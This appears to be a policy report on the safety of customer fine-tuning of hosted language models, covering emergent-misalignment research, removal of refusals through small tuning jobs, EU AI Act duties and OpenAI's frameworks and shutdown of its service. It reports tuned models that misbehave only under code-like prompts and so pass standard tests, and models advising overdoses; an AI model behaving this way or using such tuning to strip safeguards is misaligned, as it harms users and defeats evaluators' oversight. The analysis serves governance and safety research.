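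Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B but found that it depended on superficial features of the data. A small number of good examples seemed to correct the model and protect it against later bad training. That protection disappeared when the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

These criticisms weaken the exact percentages much more than the basic finding. Several teams have reproduced the effect with proper controls, and Schreiber and Goldstein used a different judge and a different test, 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. There is little evidence on whether the effect is common in ordinary work.

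### Which features of an ordinary job raise the risk

**Similarity to harmful data** has good experimental support as an explanation, though mostly in small open models. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), by He, Xia and Henderson, ranked harmless examples by how closely their effect on the weights would match that of harmful ones. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on the 100 closest produced harmful answers more than 70% of the time, against 13% for 100 chosen at random. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, the worst examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics, which no reviewer would object to and which are common in business data. *DataShield* (2026) used a different measure and newer models, and also found such examples in Alpaca and Dolly.

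A higher learning rate probably raises the risk. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. This result covers only one setting on one closed model, but the effect is large and comes from a service that customers used.

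The evidence on **the number of epochs** is mixed. In Qi and colleagues' study, more epochs did not reliably increase harm. In Fraser and colleagues' study, harm rose with more epochs or stayed at its higher level. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code tends to appear late, after models have learned an average of 93% of the task, so stopping early often avoids it. With reckless medical advice, it appeared too early for stopping early to prevent it. OpenAI's service saved GPT-4o mini only at the end of each of the last three epochs, so a customer who trains for a single epoch may have no earlier copy to return to.

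The system prompt also affects how safe a model stays after tuning. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2-Chat and Mistral 7B on harmless tasks. The models stayed much safer when the researchers left the safety instructions out of training and restored them when the models were in use. Customers who cut those instructions when shortening their prompts after tuning lose this protection. The models tested are all old now, and nobody seems to have checked whether newer closed models depend on the prompt as much.

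### Testing conduct as well as refusals

A provider could ban every malicious customer and still end up hosting unsafe models. It also can't establish that a tuned model is safe by testing another model trained on the same file, because the same data can give noticeably different results from one run to the next.

Refusal tests alone are not enough. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal when they ran StrongREJECT on their misaligned models, because the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but mostly handled harmful requests as before. Refusal tests would suit the kind of damage that Alpaca caused, but a model that tells a bored user to take an overdose could pass them. Even a general test of conduct can mislead if it produces a single number. Domingues and colleagues found that in 68% of pairs of tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, at least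 one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. Deception accounted for most of the largest gaps.

The hardest case for an assessor is a model that misbehaves only in the customer's own setting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer like code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%, with only 20% insecure code in the data. The misalignment persisted after 10,000 further examples of good behaviour. It also appeared in GPT-4.1 after tuning on the educational dataset, which had looked harmless in the original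 study.

OpenAI's checks had not blocked these models, since the researchers could still query them after tuning. A standard set of test questions is likely to miss this behaviour, because the prompts that trigger it resemble the customer's training data, and the customer will routinely send prompts like these.

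## Who answers for a fine-tuned model under EU rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts most of its duties for AI models on the provider. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Selling access through an API counts as placing it on the market, so OpenAI and Google are providers even though their customers never hold the weights. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products, have applied since 2 August 2025.

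Lawmakers noted in the AI Act's preamble that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but they didn't specify when that happens or when the company that did the tuning becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify part of this. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement of these rules on the guidelines.

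Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source, with public weights, and carries no systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the law presumes that a model carries it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

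The AI Act's heavier duties for models with systemic risk matter most for fine-tuning, because the ordinary duties concern paperwork and copyright, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. If a company sells fine-tuning only for a model without systemic risk, the Act's rules for models do not require anyone to test how tuning affects its refusals.

### The provider's own changes

In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first long stage of training on general text. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release (paragraphs 22 to 24). *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists fine-tuning among the adaptations that do not produce a new model when the original provider makes them.

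This spares a provider from starting again with each update, but the provider can't treat a risk assessment as finished. The Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Whether a customer's tuned model falls under this duty depends on who counts as having modified it.

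### When a customer becomes a provider

The Commission calls a company that alters somebody else's model a downstream modifier. Under paragraph 62, the modifier becomes the altered model's provider only when its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

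Customers often can't know that figure, because developers of closed models seldom publish it. If they can't estimate it, they use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

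A customer who passes the threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. The documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model carries systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the customer must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The guidelines explicitly limit only the lighter duties to the modification.

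The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating companies that modify a model as providers. It wrote that few modifications might meet the criterion at present and that it is mainly meant for the future. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't be "unduly burdened" over small changes.

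### How far a customer's job falls below the mark

The Commission's annex gives a rough formula for the computing used to train a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of weights (also called parameters) and D the number of tokens processed in training, counted again on each pass through the data. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion weights on 61 billion tokens for 164 passes, which makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

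Suppose a customer tunes a closed model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for each token. This size is an assumption, since developers rarely disclose it. The customer's file holds 100 million tokens and the service goes through it three times:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (3 × 100 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 0.005% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ threshold, so the customer would have to run the job more than 18,000 times to reach it. If the service uses LoRA, the real figure is probably lower, because LoRA computes updates only for the small adapter.

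The table applies the same formula and assumed model to other amounts of training. The smallest assumed job is five passes over ten examples of 200 tokens each, similar in scale to the job that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The largest is a single pass over as much legal text as OpenAI added for Harvey.

| Training | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
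| Ten short examples, five passes | 10,000 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0000002% |
| 100 million tokens, three passes | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.005% |
| 10 billion tokens, one pass | 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Enough to reach the mark | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

The limits on hosted services also keep customers far below the threshold. Microsoft's largest training file, 512 MB, holds roughly 130 million tokens of English. Fifty passes through that file, the most OpenAI allows, would come to about 0.1% of the threshold. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses more computing because the service also generates the answers it scores. The Commission would probably count that work, since for models with systemic risk it counts the computing spent on generating private training data, even data the developer throws away. But the gap is so wide that the extra computing would hardly matter.

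### Whether removing refusals is a significant change

The ten-example job falls far below the Commission's compute threshold, yet jobs of about that size have removed most of a model's refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) described this weakness four months before the guidelines appeared. The paper argues that a compute threshold is easy to measure and tends to cover the companies with the most resources. But it misses modifications that use little compute and still raise risk, such as small amounts of fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and a company can avoid it by staying just below it. A threshold based on the amount of training data has the same faults.

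The Commission's test is broader than its compute threshold. Paragraph 62 lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, so a modification could in principle meet the test by making a model more dangerous without making it more capable. The threshold is also only indicative, and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment. It explicitly allows exceptions in both directions to the 10²³ threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. But it included no such sentence for modifiers, and the FAQ treats the one-third threshold as if it were the whole rule.

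Removing a model's refusals probably raises its systemic risk in the ordinary sense. Under the Act, risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and a model that no longer refuses is more likely to help someone cause harm. On that argument, a customer who removes the refusals from a highly capable model has significantly changed its systemic risk and should become its provider, however little computing the fine-tuning took.

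Another passage in the guidelines supports the opposite view. A provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class despite passing 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission won't accept the model's safeguards as a reason (paragraph 40). It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. If refusals don't remove the systemic risk, a customer who removes the refusals exposes a risk that was already there. This is an inference, and paragraph 40 concerns only whether a model belongs in the class, not how much risk it poses. But it does show that the original provider had to manage that risk before any customer fine-tuned the model.

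*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), written eight months after the guidelines, still treats it as an open question how much change creates a new general-purpose model.

### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

The Commission could judge a modified model by how differently it behaves from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure the difference. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned the study from outside experts, and it does not represent the Commission's official position.

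Their preferred method tests the original and the altered model in four broad areas of ability, gives each model a score in each area, and adds up the differences:

d = |original₁ − altered₁| + … + |original₄ − altered₄|

If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 and the altered model scores 4, 3, 4 and 4, then d is 1. One reason for choosing a plain sum is that successive changes in the same direction add up. This would suit hosted services, where a customer can tune an already tuned model.

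The other method compares the two models' answers to individual test questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means the models always make the same choice with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would. CAPA picks up narrower changes, but its result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

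Neither method would catch the loss of refusals unless the tester looked for it. GPT-4's exam score barely moved when Zhan and colleagues removed most of its refusals, so a comparison of abilities would have shown almost no change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities can change, and its risk with them, while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work.

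They also point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects depending on the customer's goal, which is another reason to doubt a single compute threshold. But they don't set a threshold themselves, because they regard that as a policy choice.

In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that this study and five companion reports had informed its guidelines. The Commission intends to keep looking for other measures of generality and capability, and may change its treatment of modifiers as technology and the market develop. Its official page for the guidelines has the text of 18 July 2025.

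### Who does the modifying in a hosted service

Everything so far assumes that the customer modifies the model. In a hosted service that isn't obvious, because the customer sends a file and the provider does the training.

In footnote 12 of the guidelines, the Commission says that whether the original provider or a downstream actor has modified a model needs to be assessed case by case. An important factor may be "who has the control over the model's weights". The Commission gives the example of fine-tuning through an API.

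When OpenAI tunes GPT-4o for a customer on its own service, OpenAI holds the weights throughout. Judged by that factor, OpenAI is the modifier, and the tuned model is its own further development of GPT-4o. The one-third mark then doesn't apply, because it covers only downstream actors. If the base model has systemic risk, OpenAI's duty to assess and reduce that risk still covers the tuned version.

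In the footnote, though, the Commission wrote only that control of the weights "may" be important, and it didn't rule out other factors. A customer controls some important things, above all the training data, and can usually delete the tuned model at will. The Commission also distinguishes downstream modifiers from contractors by whether they act on the provider's behalf. The customer doesn't, and if anything the provider acts on the customer's instructions.

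Responsibility is harder to assign for Microsoft's service, since Microsoft tunes a model that OpenAI developed. Microsoft controls the weights, which suggests that it is responsible for the tuned model. But its tuning uses far less than a third of the computing used to train the original, so Microsoft won't become the provider if it counts as a downstream modifier. OpenAI remains the provider of GPT-4o but never sees the training file. The answer may depend on whether Microsoft acts on OpenAI's behalf when it sells tuning, and the guidelines don't address that arrangement.

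### What the original provider can foresee

The Commission explains in paragraph 65 why duties move to the modifier when a modification exceeds the one-third mark. The original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification that large will change systemic risk, so its own assessment can't cover it.

The converse would be that the original provider can foresee the changes from modifications below the threshold, and must therefore assess them. The Commission didn't write this, and it doesn't follow logically, since some small modifications might be unforeseeable too. But this reading makes the guidelines work as a whole. The Commission exempts nearly every customer, so if the original provider had no duty to consider small modifications either, nobody would have to assess the systemic risk from a kind of change that researchers have repeatedly shown to be cheap and effective. The Act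 also defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer the best argument against relying on this. Under the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products used for certain sensitive purposes, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it and covered it in the original assessment. The researchers considered whether a model's provider could do likewise by predicting some kinds and amounts of fine-tuning and putting safeguards in place beforehand. One way would be to calculate how far a given amount of tuning could change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

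That doubt seems justified for exact predictions. Before February 2025, few people would have expected training on insecure code to make a model praise Nazis. But a provider can still foresee that customers' tuning will weaken refusals, and it can measure roughly how much by tuning the model itself. Providers can also reasonably foresee more as researchers publish, so emergent misalignment is now foreseeable.

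American medical regulation offers a partial precedent. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it, including retraining its software. Changes that follow the plan and meet its acceptance criteria need no new marketing submission. Nobody has to predict exactly how the retrained model will behave, because the manufacturer tests each version against criteria agreed in advance. A company that hosts fine-tuning could test tuned models in the same way, since it has each one before the customer uses it.

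### What the Code of Practice adds

The guidelines settle who has duties, while the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how to meet them. It is a voluntary code of July 2025 that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and several of its provisions bear directly on fine-tuning:

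| Provision | What a signatory commits to |
|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Consider how easily attackers could remove a model's guardrails, as a source of systemic risk |
| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out what the model can do as fully as relevant attackers could, with fine-tuning among the methods |
| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks" |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test how well the safeguards work, including under such attacks |
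| Measure 7.6 | Update the report on the model when the case for accepting its risks no longer holds |

The Code's glossary also covers fine-tuned versions, so a signatory would struggle to argue that they fall entirely outside its assessment.

A signatory also can't easily claim it didn't know that customers could use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. Under Measure 3.1, it gathers information beyond its own tests, through methods such as literature reviews and studies of past incidents. Experiments on removing refusals through hosted fine-tuning services have been public since 2023, and some used the signatories' own services.

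Measure 5.1 looks impossible to meet with refusals alone, since fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove them. But signatories can choose safeguards that suit the way they release a model, and a provider that runs the tuned model itself can rely on screening and on filters outside the weights. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the Code gives two examples of safeguards, training a model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with registered API users. Starting with an API is cautious because users can't alter the model, but that protection is partly lost if the API lets them fine-tune it.

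The Code is less clear about what a provider owes its customers. In its opening principles, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers and accept that this may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk. Such an agreement would be the natural way for OpenAI and Microsoft to settle who checks what, but the Code's specific commitments don't include this provision.

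Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. It warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made over a model's life.

### Whether a new fine-tuning service calls for a new assessment

Companies often start offering fine-tuning some time after they release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. A provider that has already completed a risk assessment then has to decide whether the new service requires another.

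The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a light and a full form of reassessment. In the light form, signatories run quick evaluations, often automated, at trigger points that they define themselves. The Code's examples of possible triggers include changes in user access and in a model's affordances, roughly the tools and other means available to it. Letting thousands of customers train a model is a large change in user access, so it would be odd for a signatory not to treat it as a trigger, though the Code does not require signatories to adopt its examples.

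A signatory must do a full assessment before placing a model on the market, and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated report. An updated report is required when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The measure lists further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities as one example. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the updated report before putting the change on the market.

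Whether a fine-tuning service meets this test depends on the original justification. Suppose a company judged its model's biological risk acceptable because the model refuses dangerous questions and nobody outside the company can alter the weights. A fine-tuning service lets customers alter the weights and makes the refusals unreliable, so the company should redo the assessment before the service opens. If the company instead assumed from the start that an attacker could remove the refusals, tested the model in that state, and relied on output filters that will also cover tuned models, the service changes little and the company can keep its assessment. The Code lets signatories reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate.

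Assessing everything a fine-tuning service allows, once and before it opens, is a more sensible way to satisfy the same commitment than doing a full update for every job. A company might object that opening the service doesn't change the model, because the weights stay the same until a customer submits a job. Taken literally, that would call for an update per job, which would be absurd with hundreds of thousands of tuned models. The Code also provides for a separate review of a company's whole safety framework if safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. It would be hard to deny that this applies to the model's refusals once customers can tune it.

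### The case for each side

One can argue from footnote 12 and paragraph 23 that the duty falls on the provider, because it controls the weights and runs the training, so the tuned model remains its own. Even if a court rejected that argument and treated the customer as the modifier, the customer would stay below the one-third mark, and the provider would still have to assess the foreseeable effects of releasing a model that it lets customers tune. If the tuned model is legally the same model, the provider's duties to keep documentation current and report serious incidents extend to it. If it is a different model, the provider still has to consider tuning in advance, but its responsibility for what a particular tuned model does later is less certain.

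There's also a practical argument for holding the provider responsible. The provider can test a version of the model with no refusals, look for patterns across customers and block a dangerous fine-tuning job. A customer whose harmless data has weakened the model's refusals may not know it.

The argument for holding the customer responsible is that the customer decides what the model learns and may have promised in a contract not to use harmful data. Providers such as Microsoft have promised to look at customers' data as little as possible, so they could hardly answer for what it contains. On this view, the Commission can treat the customer as a provider under paragraph 62, because the customer has significantly changed the model's systemic risk and the compute threshold is only indicative.

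That argument is persuasive for someone who strips out a model's refusals on purpose, but it works badly as a general rule. A customer that became the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess its systemic risks and keep it secure, even though it has never held the weights. Malicious customers would ignore these duties, and innocent ones wouldn't know they had them. Placing the duties on the original provider fits the legal text better and would make it much more likely that somebody tests the model.

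Customers still have duties when they build a tuned model into a product. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider under Article 25 of the Act. Where relevant, the initial provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes. From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider of a high-risk system that includes a tuned model must also declare the accuracy users can expect. These rules concern the finished product and its purpose. A bank that tunes a model to assess loan applications might have to show that the model's scores are accurate, but this would not reveal whether the model had also become more likely to help with malware.

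### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It acts through its AI Office, which can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model and require a provider to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds products on a model may also file a complaint against the model's provider.

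Enforcement began only two months ago, so there has been little time for a case to test how footnote 12 applies to a hosted service. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience, enforcement or a Court of Justice ruling makes it necessary. It also plans to take into account that outside testers' methods may be inconsistent at first.

A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole life. The deadline covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and most of the other closed models from the published refusal experiments. If a tuned model is legally the same model as its base, the deadline would also seem to cover a version of GPT-4o that a customer tunes today. A provider that accepts responsibility for its customers' tuned models would therefore have an extra year to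 show that it has met its duties for the older ones.

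## What developers promise and offer on customer fine-tuning

The Code of Practice lets each signatory choose which events lead it to reassess a model. OpenAI named fine-tuning as one such event in its rules three months before the Code came out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

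OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under these rules: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It rates a model Critical if the model could create a new kind of threat, for example by carrying out novel attacks on well-defended computer systems when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to have safeguards for a Critical model during development too.

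### When OpenAI would reassess a model

OpenAI prepares two reports to support each decision. The Capabilities Report records what the model can do. The Safeguards Report describes how the model could lead to severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

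OpenAI applies the framework again when it changes how it offers an existing model and the change makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. It does so only if the change has a plausible chance of bringing the model to a threshold whose risks the existing Safeguards Report doesn't address.

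The condition makes a large difference. If OpenAI opened fine-tuning on a model it had rated High for cybersecurity, the Capabilities Report would mostly still apply, because OpenAI already measures dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, but the Safeguards Report might not. OpenAI lists three claims it could make there about malicious users: the model refuses them and resists jailbreaks, monitoring would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. A customer can make the first claim false with ten training examples. Tuning doesn't affect the other two, so OpenAI would have to show that monitoring and vetting were enough without refusals.

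Opening a fine-tuning service for a weaker model would probably not trigger anything under the framework. When OpenAI published it on 15 April 2025, the company wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the newest models it has let customers tune on its self-service platform, carry version dates of 14 and 16 April 2025. OpenAI didn't name them, but the same reasoning would apply to them, since a customer who removes a model's refusals doesn't create a severe risk if the model poses none without them.

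### Whether a tuned model counts as a new model

OpenAI explains in a footnote that models it fine-tunes from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. The same applies to models it compresses or trains to copy a larger one.

The footnote refers to models that "we" fine-tune. A customer's job doesn't clearly fit that description, because OpenAI runs the training but the customer supplies the data. The European Commission left a similar question open in its own footnote on who modifies a model. The question matters less for OpenAI's footnote, because a tuned version of a weak model would need no separate assessment under either reading.

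The exception for increased capability is harder to apply. A customer could in principle use reinforcement fine-tuning to make a model noticeably better at finding security flaws. As OpenAI has described its checks on finished tuned models, they test for harmful answers in 13 categories but don't measure skill, so a model could pass all of them after becoming much more capable.

OpenAI is also less clear about how hard its testers should try to bring out a model's abilities. It wants them to match the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if the weights will be released. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model have some of the same power over it, but OpenAI doesn't mention them in this passage. Since it says elsewhere that fine-tuning can make a report out of date, the consistent reading is that testers should allow for customers' fine-tuning too.

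Most of the damage that researchers have found in tuned models falls outside the framework. A tuned GPT-4o that tells a bored user to take an overdose could do terrible harm to that person without coming near the threshold of thousands of deaths. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. If a customer repeated Pelrine and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4 learned to spread misinformation about Hillary Clinton, OpenAI's usage policies and its checks on tuned models would apply, but the framework would not.

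The text may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of its models to do so, and still cited the 2025 framework.

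### Frameworks written for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, but the new framework has a much lower bar for harm. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, which OpenAI had dropped from the older framework.

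This wider scope could cover more of the harm that a tuned model might do, but OpenAI doesn't mention customer fine-tuning anywhere in the chapter on assessing and reducing systemic risk. Two of its general promises could still apply. OpenAI promises to fit its safeguards to how it distributes a model, and to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If the justification depends on refusals, opening a fine-tuning service is an obvious condition of that kind. OpenAI uses the same document for California and the EU, so regulators in both places have the same general promises and no specific one about tuned models.

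Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised differently. The current version, in force since 8 July, has chapters on a safety roadmap and on regular Risk Reports, which outside reviewers examine, but no chapter or subsection on customer fine-tuning. This omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions, because a general rule on when to issue a Risk Report could cover a new fine-tuning service without naming it.

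Customers tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, so Amazon sells the tuning while Anthropic writes the safety policy. The same division exists when Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI's models.

### What customers can tune

By the time OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service, it offered only a few, older models for tuning. The table shows the models listed in OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* in late August 2026 and the shutdown dates OpenAI announced in April and October 2026.

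| Base model | Version date | Tuning offered in August 2026 | Tuned versions stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | Supervised, with images | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Supervised and preference | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | Supervised and preference | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | Supervised and preference | 23 October 2026 |
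| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Reinforcement | 23 October 2026 |

No model from GPT-5 onwards was on the list, although the same guide advised customers to start new work with GPT-5.6. The gap used to be much smaller. OpenAI's first version of GPT-4o is dated 13 May 2024, and OpenAI opened the model to tuning for customers on every paid plan about three months later, on 20 August (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). More than sixteen months separate GPT-4.1 from OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI will switch off the original GPT-5 in December 2026, probably without ever having opened it to self-service tuning.

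OpenAI gives its most capable cybersecurity model to far fewer people than its ordinary models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November 2026 that the model went first to selected members of a programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI used it to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, which is far beyond what a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can do.

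When OpenAI announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, business customers could still tune Google's Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Published experiments give a rough idea of how far the models available for tuning lagged behind the newest ones. In February 2025, the strongest Claude model that FAR.AI's researchers could tune was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in a family that was almost a year old. The newest Gemini model that researchers have tried to tune to weaken its refusals, in published work, is 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. But researchers may choose small models to save money, so this doesn't reliably show which models Google lets customers tune.

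### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI told customers on 7 May 2026 that it was ending self-service fine-tuning, and its *Deprecations* sets out the stages. From that day, organisations that had never tuned a model could no longer start. On 2 July, OpenAI also stopped new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Sawers reports that OpenAI has ruled out adding models or features in the meantime.

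Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI shuts down the base model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who finishes tuning one of these models on the last permitted day will have about eight days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer, which it says may be possible in some cases.

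Three months' notice is also half of OpenAI's usual minimum, and OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the difference. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer worried that they had wasted money tuning GPT-4.1 mini. Another replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and that there would be six months' warning.

In practice, reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end more than two months before the official end of new jobs. OpenAI listed only o4-mini for it and set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its tuned versions. Since OpenAI had ruled out adding models, customers would then have had no model left to train with a grader. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same shutdown date.

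By mid-January, OpenAI will have shut down every model on which researchers have publicly shown that its hosted fine-tuning service could remove refusals. Nobody outside the company will then be able to repeat those experiments on its platform or use them to check a new defence. The extra time that EU law gives older models, until August 2027, will matter little for OpenAI's own service, although Microsoft could still be hosting some of the same models.

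### The reasons OpenAI gave

In an email to customers, quoted by Sawers, OpenAI explained the closure by saying that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. It did not give safety as a reason in the passages he quotes. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, a customer speculated that the aim might be to save money, and others have speculated that there might be a shortage of computing power.

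The argument about cost is plausible. Customers used tuning largely to shorten their prompts, so what they save depends on how much shorter the prompts become and how much more a tuned model costs per token. If tuning removes a share *s* of the prompt, the customer saves on input when

(1 − s) × price of the tuned model < price of the untuned model

In 2024 OpenAI charged $3.75 per million input tokens for a tuned GPT-4o. If tuning let a customer shorten its prompt by 80%, as Indeed did on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the input cost would fall to the equivalent of $0.75 per million tokens of the original prompt. An untuned model that did the job equally well for less than that would handle the long prompt more cheaply. As providers release better small models at low prices, fewer customers will save money by tuning. Training adds little to the cost, since a job that processes 300,000 tokens costs $7.50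 at the 2024 price of $25 per million. The labour of collecting examples, testing the result and starting again when the provider retires the base model costs far more.

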